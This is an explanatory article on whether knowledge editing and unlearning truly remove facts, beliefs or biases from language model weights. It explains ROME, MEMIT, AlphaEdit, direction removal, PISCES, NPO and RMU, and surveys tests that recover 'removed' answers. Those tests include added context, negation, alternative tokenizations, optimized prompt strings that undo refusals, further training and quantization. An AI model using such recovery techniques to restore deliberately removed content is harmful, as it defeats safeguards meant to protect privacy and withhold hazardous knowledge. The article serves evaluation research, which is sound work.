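# Does removing a belief or bias from a language model's weights leave traces that can return?

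## What does it mean to remove a belief or bias from a model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a training process sets using a vast body of writing. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so when a finished model gives an outdated answer, repeats somebody's private details or relies on a stereotype, engineers often change some of its weights directly instead. Weight surgery is any such change meant to alter one fact, belief, bias or behaviour and leave the rest alone. Knowledge editing is weight surgery that replaces one stored answer with another, for example to update a country's capital. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data or facts.

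After such a change, the model may well stop giving the old answer, but it is hard to tell whether the old content has left the weights. Nobody wrote that content in by hand, and training does not produce a list of facts with known locations. What "removal" could mean depends on how the weights produce a word.

### How a transformer produces the next word

Today's language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Given the prompt "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high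 probability and "banana" a low one. To write more than one token, the program picks a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Each layer has two parts, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network). The attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, which is how the vector at "in" comes to contain information about New Orleans. The MLP then processes the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector that leaves a layer is the vector that entered plus both outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which all layers communicate. After the last layer, the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score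 for each token.

Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. This matters for removal because a late layer can change the answer by outweighing an early one, while the early layer's contribution stays the same.

A model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the model computes new vectors, called activations, for each prompt. Weight surgery changes the weights, while most of the tools for checking its results examine the activations.

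### Facts, beliefs and biases

Researchers who edit models define a fact narrowly. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). In this sense, a model has the fact if it outputs the object when given a prompt containing the subject and the relation.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) finds it too simple to infer that a model has beliefs from its correct answers. The inference is that a model that correctly names the capital of France knows what it is, and that knowledge is a kind of belief. But even a mind with beliefs has other states that represent the world, and the inference gives no reason to count the model's states as beliefs. Some sceptics go further and hold that a system that only predicts sequences cannot know anything. Herrmann and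 Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs, and propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. It should be accurate where the model ought to be right, coherent under negation and rephrasing, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output.

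Removing a belief is hard because a model can use it in many different tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). A model that believed this would use the figure when writing code for a smart oven, let it affect an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, and defend it when a second model argued against it. Edits aimed at particular weights did badly on such tests, often establishing one consequence of the claim without changing the others.

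A belief in a model is a proposition that should shape many answers, including answers to questions that never mention it. A model can also acquire a belief without anyone stating it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that ten models trained on immediate reactions, all written from one core belief, shifted towards that belief at every other level of cognition the researchers measured. In roles that the training had not used, the shift was 44 to 88% as large. If a belief can spread that way, deleting the sentence that states it may remove little of the belief's effect on other answers.

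A bias is harder to pin down than a belief. It is a systematic tilt across many answers, and perhaps no single sentence expresses it. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) watched philosophy students inspect a small Llama model. One student entered the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". One prompt proves very little, and the student was unsure what to conclude, but it illustrates how a bias could be present partway through the computation and absent from the answer.

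### Suppression and erasure

Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it completes "The capital of France is" with "Lyon" instead of "Paris". The edit may have erased the original fact from the weights, in which case no test recovers it better than it would from a model that never learned it. Or the edit may have only suppressed the fact, so that it is still in the weights but ordinary questions no longer bring it out.

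The ordinary question can't distinguish a suppressed association from a removed one. In a made-up example, the old association still adds 5 points to the score of "Paris", and the edit adds 9 points to "Lyon". Probabilities depend exponentially on the unembedding's scores, so a lead of 4 points makes "Lyon" about 55 times as likely as "Paris". The model says "Lyon" nearly every time, as would a model that no longer had the association with Paris. But in the suppressed model, anything that weakens the push towards "Lyon" by more than 4 points brings "Paris" back. Repeating the question will not expose this difference, so the tester has to ask something else or examine the model's internals.

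*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes the point mathematically. An observer's ability to learn sensitive content from the output depends on the model's last stage, which turns internal states into words. Training can make that stage insensitive to the content, but the rest of the network determines what the internal states encode. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows this in toy networks trained to stop reporting one feature of their input. The researchers had frozen the part that encodes the input, so the feature was bound to survive there. In some of the networks, putting back a saved constant in the output stage was enough to make them report the feature again.

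Researchers define removal differently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, even if light further training can bring some of it back. By the definition above, knowledge that returns more easily than a model could learn it from scratch was only suppressed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds a level between silence and true forgetting, at which the internal representation is weaker but partly recoverable. It places most methods that work by further training at the level of silence.

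Removal may have succeeded even if a faint trace of the old answer remains. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", notes that even a model retrained without the removed text may give the old answer some probability if the remaining text supports it. The model being tested for removal should be compared with that retrained model.

### How researchers score an edit

Editing papers usually report three measures. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the original prompt. Generalization is the share for which it also gives the new answer to paraphrases of that prompt. Locality, which some papers call specificity, is the degree to which unrelated knowledge and behaviour stay unchanged. Meng and colleagues reported 99.8% efficacy for their editing method, ROME, on a standard set of 10,000 records.

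Scores like that overstate how well edits work, partly because the test of efficacy reuses the prompt from the edit itself. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that the usual procedure also inflates scores in two other ways. Testers feed the model the correct answer token by token while it responds, and they cut off the response at the length of the correct answer, so later mistakes never appear. When Yang and colleagues let an edited Llama model answer freely, six editing methods averaged 38.5% on questions it had failed before editing, compared with about 96% in earlier work.

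The generalization score covers only paraphrases of the question. It doesn't cover what follows from the new fact, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses separate scores for logical consequences, questions that combine two facts, and other names for the same subject. Generalization also doesn't cover how the model answers when other text comes before the question. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, tested a Llama model edited with AlphaEdit, a later method. The model scored 100% on efficacy, 84% on generalization and 89% on locality, but it gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases when a Wikipedia summary of that answer was placed before the question. Xie and colleagues picked their test cases because they showed such reversals, so the figure does not estimate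 how often edits fail in general. It does show that all three scores can be high while the old answer is still easy to elicit.

Locality tests check whether an edit changed anything other than the removed content, so they cannot show whether that content survives. They are also an imprecise measure of damage. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested an unedited Llama model on 2,000 locality questions from a common dataset, and its answers matched the listed ones only about 33% of the time. A score against the listed answers is therefore a poor measure of whether an edit changed the model's other answers. Another common version of the test passes a model as long as it prefers the old answer to the edited one on a neighbouring question, so it can miss large changes.

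*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) lists three criteria for unlearning: efficacy (the model no longer gives the answer), utility (the model keeps its other knowledge) and privacy (an adversary cannot tell a forgotten fact from one the model never learned). Privacy is the closest of these to erasure, and the three editing measures include nothing like it.

### Kinds of pressure

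Pressure is any condition harsher than the original question. The table applies the main kinds to the model that now says "Lyon".

| Pressure | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Puts the same question differently | "Which city is France's capital?" |
| Misleading context | Places text about the old answer before the question | A paragraph on Paris, then the question |
| Challenge | Tells the model to doubt itself, or argues with it | "Answer from first principles" |
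| Chained reasoning | Asks a multi-hop question, which needs two or more facts | "Which river runs through the capital of France?" |
| Unusual tokens | Splits the same characters into different tokens | "Fr" and "ance" for "France" |
| Further training | Trains the model briefly, then asks again | Training on other capitals first |
| Compression | Stores the weights at lower precision (quantization) | The same question to a smaller copy |

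A removed belief can return after further training or compression changes the weights, or after a change to the input alone. Baser and colleagues found that 38.6% of alternative ways of splitting the input into tokens brought back the answer from before the edit or unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearning had mostly suppressed the sentence pattern around a forgotten name. When the researchers supplied that pattern, the model produced the name for about nine in ten queries. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that further training brought back supposedly erased knowledge even when the new data was unrelated to it, though only in small networks.

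### Two tools for looking inside

With the logit lens, a researcher applies the unembedding step to a middle layer instead of the last one and reads the result as words. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the layer 20 vector at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. On an edited model, the lens can reveal an old answer that never reaches the output. Xie and colleagues used it to find late attention modules that raised the old answer's probability.

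The lens is only an approximation. Later layers may overwrite a word that ranks high at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never shows up as a top-ranked word. The lens also works poorly on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows a passage on which it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. If "Paris" doesn't appear in the lens's output, that is therefore only weak evidence that the information is gone from the model.

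Activation patching tests what an activation does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting activations in one run with saved activations from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output. For example, suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the vector at one layer and position with the corresponding vector from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that vector was sufficient to carry the difference. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information was elsewhere.

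Meng and colleagues used an early form of this, causal tracing, to look for facts in GPT-2 XL. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 statements. Restoring a single clean vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, raised the probability by 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that position came from MLP layers, which is why many editing methods target them.

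Patching one place at a time generally cannot establish whether a component's effect would stay the same after another component changed, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction they looked for was more than ten times as visible when they patched two places together. Such interactions can be small. In one well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, changing an upstream attention head altered a later head's effect by a median of only 2.62%. But a search that patches each component alone could miss an old answer that depends on two components acting together.

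## How do the methods change the weights?

Engineers can rewrite one association in an MLP, remove a direction from a layer's output, switch off neurons, subtract learned features, or train the model against examples of the unwanted content. Each method changes only some of the weights, so the old answer may survive in the rest.

### Rewriting one association

The first of an MLP's two weight matrices, followed by a nonlinear step, turns the incoming vector into a list of neuron activations. The second matrix, W, turns those activations into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a store of keys and values, an idea that Meng and colleagues took from 1970s research on associative memory. A key k is the list of neuron activations for some input, such as the name "France". Its value, Wk, is the vector that the MLP adds for that key, and it may carry information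 about the country's capital.

To make the key fetch a new value, v*, ROME replaces W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The term v* − Wk is the gap between the new value and the old one. C is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys from ordinary text (Meng and colleagues used a sample of Wikipedia), so it records which directions keys usually point in. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that W′k equals v* exactly. W′ has the smallest squared error on the pairs already in the store of all the matrices that send k to v*.

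*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes ROME's change to the weights as "rank-one", meaning it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. The edit therefore moves the output for every key along the same line, from the old value towards the new one, and only the distance differs from key to key.

ROME first computes the key by placing the subject's name after each of 50 short random openings, running the model on the results, and averaging the activations at the name's last token. It then searches by gradient descent for a value that makes the model give the new answer. The search also penalizes changes in how the model completes "France is a", so that the model still describes France as a country. ROME changes the weights only in the last step, when it applies the formula to a single layer.

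The edit leaves every other layer unchanged, along with the attention heads and the first matrix of the edited MLP. It also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits.

### A worked example

Suppose that each key has only three numbers and that C is the identity matrix I, so no direction is more common than another. Three wordings of a question produce the keys k₁ = (1, 0, 0), k₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and k₃ = (0.3, 0, 0.954), all of length 1. Before the edit, the matrix W has the columns v, 0.333v and 0.734v, so it maps all three keys to the old value, v.

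If an engineer edits at k₁, the formula simplifies to W′ = W + (v* − v)k₁ᵀ. Any key x that used to return v now returns v + (k₁ᵀx)(v* − v), where k₁ᵀx measures how much x overlaps with k₁.

| Wording | Key | Overlap with k₁ | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the edit | k₁ | 1 | 100% new |
| A close one | k₂ | 0.8 | 80% new, 20% old |
| A distant one | k₃ | 0.3 | 30% new, 70% old |

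The edit changed the first column of W from v to v*. The second and third columns still hold multiples of v, and k₃ draws mostly on the third. A tester who used only k₁ would not detect the old value in those two columns.

These percentages describe a mixture of vectors, and the chance that the model gives the old answer also depends on what later layers do with the mixture. If v* is strong enough, 30% of it could still produce the new answer. Whether rewording a question changes the key depends on which part is reworded. In GPT-style models, a token's vector depends only on the text up to that token, so rewording the part after "France" doesn't change the key at "France". Different text before the name can change the key, and so can another name for the country. ROME's first step uses random openings to make the key less sensitive to earlier text.

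In a real model C is not the identity. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues derived the general form of the overlap between an edited key kᵢ and another key kⱼ, which is (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkⱼ / (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkᵢ. They studied unrelated facts, for which any nonzero overlap means damage. Among 128 facts, they found such overlap at every layer of every model they tested, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, although most values were close to zero. A clean edit needs an overlap near 1 between all wordings of one fact and near 0 between different facts. The engineer has little control over these overlaps because pretraining has already fixed the keys.

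### Many edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced, inserts thousands together by adding to W the matrix

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts to change, and R holds the gaps between their new and old values. C₀ is an average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly MEMIT protects existing associations.

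According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference is that ROME imposes the new fact as a strict equality, while MEMIT only minimizes the squared error. MEMIT can therefore leave some of the old value in place even at the edited key. In the worked example, with C₀ = I and k₁ as the only edit, its formula would move the value at k₁ only halfway to the new one. Real values of C₀ are very different, and MEMIT can also close more of the gap by spreading the change over a range of layers (3 to 8 in the model GPT-J). It edits the layers in order, reruns the model after each edit, and has each layer supply an equal share of the change still needed. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was 96.7%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row gave 21.0%, below the unedited model's 26.4%.

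*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects existing facts more strictly. It estimates the keys to preserve from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, finds directions along which those keys are close to zero, and uses these directions to build a projection matrix P. It then multiplies the update Δ by P before adding it to the weights W. Because Pk₀ is approximately zero for every preserved key k₀, (W + ΔP)k₀ is approximately Wk₀, and the values of the preserved facts barely change. After 2,000 sequential edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, AlphaEdit had 98.9% efficacy, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT.

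The same protection could hinder removal. P discards part of every key, including the keys of the fact the engineer wants to change. If an unusual wording of that fact has a key that lies mostly in the protected directions, the edit will have little effect on it, and that wording will still retrieve the old value.

### Removing a direction

A bias has no single key to edit, but it may correspond to a direction in the model's vectors. If r is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the engineer can replace W with

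W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

For any key k, the new output is Wk − r(rᵀWk). This is the usual output minus the part that lies along r.

Gender is the standard example. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) describes how to find a gender direction among word embeddings. Researchers subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", "woman" from "man", and so on, then compute the main direction these differences share. Suppose this direction is r = (1, 0) and a layer's output for "nurse" is (−2, 5), where the −2 indicates a lean towards "she". The projection removes the −2, so the output becomes (0, 5). The software package *FairLangProc* (2025) applies the same projection to hidden vectors while the model runs, without changing the weights.

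Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, built the projection into the weights of LLaMA models. Their method, DAMA, finds the directions that best connect prompts about professions with the pronouns "he", "she" and "they". In the 7-billion-parameter model, they removed 256 directions from each of nine MLP layers in the upper part of the network. The effect of a profession's stereotype on the model's preference for "he" over "she" then fell from 0.235 to about zero. But the effect of factual gender, which a word has by definition, also fell, from 0.320 to 0.038, so the removed directions evidently carried both kinds of information.

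*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) describes 2DAMA, a later version of the method that is designed to preserve the directions that carry factual gender. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it kept more of the factual effect than the same method without this step (0.206 against 0.159), but also more of the stereotype effect (0.119 against 0.098).

Direction removal stops only the edited layers from writing along r. The attention heads and unedited MLPs can still do so, and whatever earlier layers wrote along r passes through the residual stream unchanged. The method also leaves any part of the bias that lies in other directions. On WinoBias, a test of which person a pronoun refers to, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was 40.3 points more accurate on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. After DAMA, the gap was still 31.5 points.

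### Zeroing neurons

Each number in a key is the activation of one neuron, and each neuron has a corresponding column in W. The MLP's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. To zero a neuron, an engineer sets its column to zero.

In the worked example, zeroing the first neuron before any edit makes k₁ fetch nothing. But k₂ still fetches 20% of the old value and k₃ still fetches 70%, just as after the ROME edit, because both operations change only the first column. Unlike the ROME edit, zeroing adds no new answer.

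*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of methods that look for the neurons or weights most responsible for the target knowledge and prune or edit only those. But neurons rarely correspond to single concepts. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) explains that one neuron may serve several concepts, and one concept may spread over many neurons. Pruning a few neurons therefore leaves the rest of the concept in place, while pruning many damages unrelated knowledge. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the pruning of concept-related neurons "often brittle".

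Meng and colleagues tested a related method, Knowledge Neurons, on GPT-2 XL. It selects neurons by their influence on the answer and then adds to their weights instead of zeroing them. The edited model preferred the new answer in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before the edit. This suggests that editing a few influential neurons gives little control over a fact, although the experiment didn't test zeroing.

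### Subtracting learned features

PISCES, the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, handles mixed neurons by splitting each neuron's vector into parts and removing only some of them. It splits the vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe a vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set. PISCES uses autoencoders that other teams had trained on MLP outputs. Those outputs are sums of neuron vectors, so the autoencoders can also split the neuron vectors themselves.

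To remove the concept "Harry Potter", PISCES first applies the unembedding to every feature and keeps those whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens mostly concern Harry Potter. A person checks the selection. PISCES then finds the neurons where these features are strong, sets the features to negative values, reassembles the vectors and writes them back into W. It skips the other neurons because the autoencoder reproduces vectors imperfectly and the small errors would add up.

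Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed eleven concepts in this way from two models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, accuracy on questions about the removed concepts fell to 7.7% of its original level, while accuracy on similar subjects stayed at 87.6%. With MEMIT, the figures were 24.5% and 58.7%.

PISCES gets closer to deletion than the other methods that work on MLPs, but it may not erase a concept completely. It sets the concept's features to negative values, which push against the concept, whereas setting them to zero would only remove their contribution. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from suppressing content that remains in other parts of the network. PISCES does not change attention heads, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge may also store knowledge, or neurons below the threshold. It also can't remove what the autoencoder never learned to represent. It worked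 well for golf and baseball, which had clear features, and worse for uranium, which did not.

### Training against the content

The remaining methods train the model further, without picking out an association, a direction or a neuron. They use a forget set of text to unlearn and usually a retain set of text on which the model should behave as before. The training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour.

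In gradient ascent, the loss is the average log-probability that the model gives to the forget set:

L = average of log π(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the text y after the prompt x. Ordinary training raises this probability, and gradient ascent lowers it to try to reverse the original training. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows why gradient ascent often ruins the model. The logarithm of the probability has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling forever. In a simple classifier, the updates to the weights do not shrink once the model has unlearned an example. Training keeps changing the weights, and after a while the model writes gibberish.

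Their alternative, NPO (negative preference optimization), compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original:

L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + ρ^β), where ρ = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

π₀ is the original model's probability, and β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the same gradient as gradient ascent, multiplied by 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β). At the start ρ is 1 and so is the multiplier. Once training has cut the probability of an answer to a hundredth of its original value, the multiplier is about 0.02 if β is 1, so that example has almost no further effect on the weights. If β is 0.1 the multiplier is still about 0.77, and as β approaches zero NPO turns into gradient ascent.

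Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Earlier methods struggled to remove 10% of the data. NPO, combined with training on the data the model should keep, gave reasonable results at 50%.

Both methods may change any weight in the network, but their losses depend only on the probabilities the model assigns to output text. NPO's gradient shrinks once the model is unlikely to produce the forget set, even if earlier layers still encode the knowledge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that such training changes many unrelated weights and often leaves intact the weights that hold the knowledge.

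RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the activations instead. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives its loss, which in slightly simplified notation is

L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

h(x) is the activation at one chosen layer for the input x, and h₀(x) is the activation of the original model at the same layer. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, which stays fixed throughout training. The constant c sets how large the target is, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term drives the activations for unwanted text towards a meaningless vector, and the second holds all other activations where they were.

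Layers after the chosen one do not affect this loss, so RMU does not change them. They can still do whatever they could do before with a normal activation, but RMU prevents this by giving them an abnormal one.

Dang and colleagues give some evidence that disturbing the activations causes most of the drop in accuracy. They applied variants of RMU to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. In one variant, the target was the original activation plus a large random vector, and accuracy fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about what guessing among four options would give. In another, the target was the original activation without its component along a random direction, and accuracy fell only to 50.2%. The first variant's target still contains the whole original activation, so a low score after this kind of training is compatible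 with the old content remaining under the noise.

### Does it matter where the fact sits?

Most of these methods require choosing a layer to edit, and the layer that stores the fact seems the natural choice. Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layers this way, after causal tracing suggested that MLPs in the middle of the network store facts. When they tried edits at every layer of GPT-2 XL, edits to the middle layers also generalized best, with a peak at layer 18. They took this as confirmation that the facts were stored in those layers.

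That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked 652 facts that GPT-J knew, one by one. Edits at layer 6 worked slightly less well for the facts that causal tracing finds around layer 6 (a correlation of −0.13), though they should work best for those facts if a fact's location matters. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

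ROME's success score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they got much the same result with other editing methods, with scores for paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and with GPT-2 XL. They also tried a version of the task that aimed to make the true answer unlikely instead of inserting a false one. Knowing where the fact is stored should help with this version if it helps with any. Across all the combinations of task and method, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

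Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact, but not where an edit would best change the answer. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up across five or ten others. Their experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

Overriding could also explain why changing a single layer is enough to replace a fact. This is puzzling because earlier work found that transformers can retrieve the same fact by several routes, and that later layers partly compensate when researchers disable one. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) starts from this puzzle and proposes that ROME and MEMIT suppress the other routes without erasing them. If so, a successful edit at layer 6 does not show that the fact was stored there, or that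 it is gone from the layers where it was stored.

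## Does the old answer return when the question is put differently?

The old answer often returns for edited facts. Models that gave the new answer to the original question and most paraphrases have gone back to the old one when researchers put other text before the question, split it into unusual tokens or added a trained prefix. Unlearning methods vary more, and in a comparison of eight, several withstood every rewording tested. All of these tests change only the input, not the weights.

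### Negations and true-or-false questions

Edited models can give the new answer even when the prompt is negated. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine editing methods on a Llama and a Qwen model, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. When the researchers then gave the model a sentence about what her mother tongue is *not*, it supplied "English". On the dataset that contains this example, the Llama model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. When the researchers put the "not" in the edit instead and asked the ordinary question, the model still gave answers like "English" in 81.5% of cases.

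Much of this results from where these methods make the edit. Words after the name do not change its key, so the edited layers add the same push towards "English" at the name whether "is" or "is not" follows. Only the rest of the network can respond to the "not".

Liu and colleagues conclude that editing exploits shortcuts and does not change the model's belief about the fact. The negation test is weaker evidence for this than they suggest. They give no results for unedited models, which might also complete a negated sentence with the usual answer. The effect also nearly vanished on one dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, where the same kind of edited model gave the new answer to 77.5% of the ordinary prompts but only 6.2% of the negated ones. Negation did not bring the old answer back either, since on the first dataset the new answer was still more probable than the old one after 91.4% of the negated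 prompts.

Their true-or-false test is more informative about the old belief. The model had to judge a statement of the new fact, for example that Darrieux's mother tongue is English. After editing with MEMIT, the Llama model answered "true" to 64.6% of the statements and the Qwen model to 37.3%, although both had given the new answer to more than 93% of the ordinary prompts. The researchers left out statements that a model had called true both before and after the edit, so most of the failures are presumably statements that it called false both times. The edit made "English" a likely word after the name but had much less influence on whether the model answered "true".

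### Text that names the old answer

Xie and colleagues kept the question the same but put text before it: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a leading question that contained it. For instance, after an edit that changed the model's answer for the President of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the leading question was whether Joe Biden was the President. They tested seven editing methods, and the table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave the old answer after four of them.

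| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Leading question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new fact | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Fine-tuning reverted least often but did the most damage, with locality scores between 34% and 52%, compared with about 90% for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's high figures in the first two columns fit the suspicion that its protection of existing facts also protects the old answer. But the pattern is not general, since in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, MEMIT reverted slightly more often than AlphaEdit after a Wikipedia summary (74.2% against 72.6%).

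Every case in the test set had already reverted at least once, so none of these figures is a general failure rate. Xie and colleagues selected the 1,011 cases from the CounterFact dataset using ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND. They did not use AlphaEdit in the selection, so its 72.5% figure suggests that facts that revert after one kind of edit tend to revert after another.

A bigger problem is that all three kinds of text name the old answer. A model given a paragraph about Paris may answer "Paris" because the word is in the prompt, whether or not its weights still connect Paris with France. Testing with a paragraph about an unrelated city would show how much of the effect is copying, but Xie and colleagues report no such test. Editing may also change how a model uses documents in general. According to *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from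 bad* (2026), a long series of edits changes how much a model relies on its memory versus an external document, even for unedited facts. If a heavily edited model reverts to the old answer after a Wikipedia summary, this change could be part of the reason.

Xie and colleagues also traced the reversal inside the network. At the last token of the subject's name, the added text slowed the build-up of the new answer between roughly layers 5 and 15. The old answer overtook the new one only in later layers, at the last token of the prompt, where certain attention heads wrote the old answer into the residual stream. In the Llama model edited with ROME, the researchers switched off every head whose output, read with the logit lens, gave the old answer a probability above 10%. This lowered the old answer's probability in the model's final output from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from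 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer was still ahead, so these heads cause only part of the reversal.

Xie and colleagues believe that these heads hold the original knowledge, which is plausible because ROME and MEMIT change only MLPs. But the old answer appears earlier in these prompts, and a head that only copied it from there would look much the same.

Their small experiment on unlearning is less open to this objection. They used gradient ascent to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refuse questions about chosen subjects. For each question, they then optimized a string of text, which need not contain the answer, until the model answered again. Late attention heads were again active. When the researchers removed the 10% of components in those heads' output matrices that contributed most to the old answer, its probability fell from 54.0% to 29.0%. The experiment covers only 50 questions,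 all chosen because the string had worked.

Testers can also rule out copying by leaving the old answer out of the prompt. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes a prompt from earlier work that insists the new answer is wrong without naming another. If the model responds with the old answer, it cannot have copied it from the prompt.

A model may fail to give an edited fact when the surrounding text changes, even if that text doesn't contradict the fact. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) examined edits made by training a model on a passage of prose. The model learned each new fact together with the text before it, so it often failed to recall the fact when given only the question. Adding the original text almost restored recall. *SUIT* (2025) reports that its editing method consistently beat earlier ones on CHED, which tests whether a model still gives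 the edited fact after varied opening text. A model that fails this test may have given a third answer instead of the old one.

### The same question in different tokens

Changing the tokenization is a cleaner test because the prompt's wording stays the same and contains no old answer to copy. A tokenizer normally splits a text in one fixed way, but the same text can be split into tokens in many other ways, and a model can often still respond sensibly.

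Baser and colleagues' average recovery of 38.6% covers five models, six datasets and six methods, with 30 random splits of each prompt. Individual results ranged from 19.7% to 58.9%. Recovery was highest on questions about real authors with Locate-then-Unlearn, a method that finds the neurons behind some content and unlearns them. AlphaEdit did best overall but had some of the worst results with Xie and colleagues' added text, so resistance to one kind of prompt change is evidently a poor guide to resistance to another.

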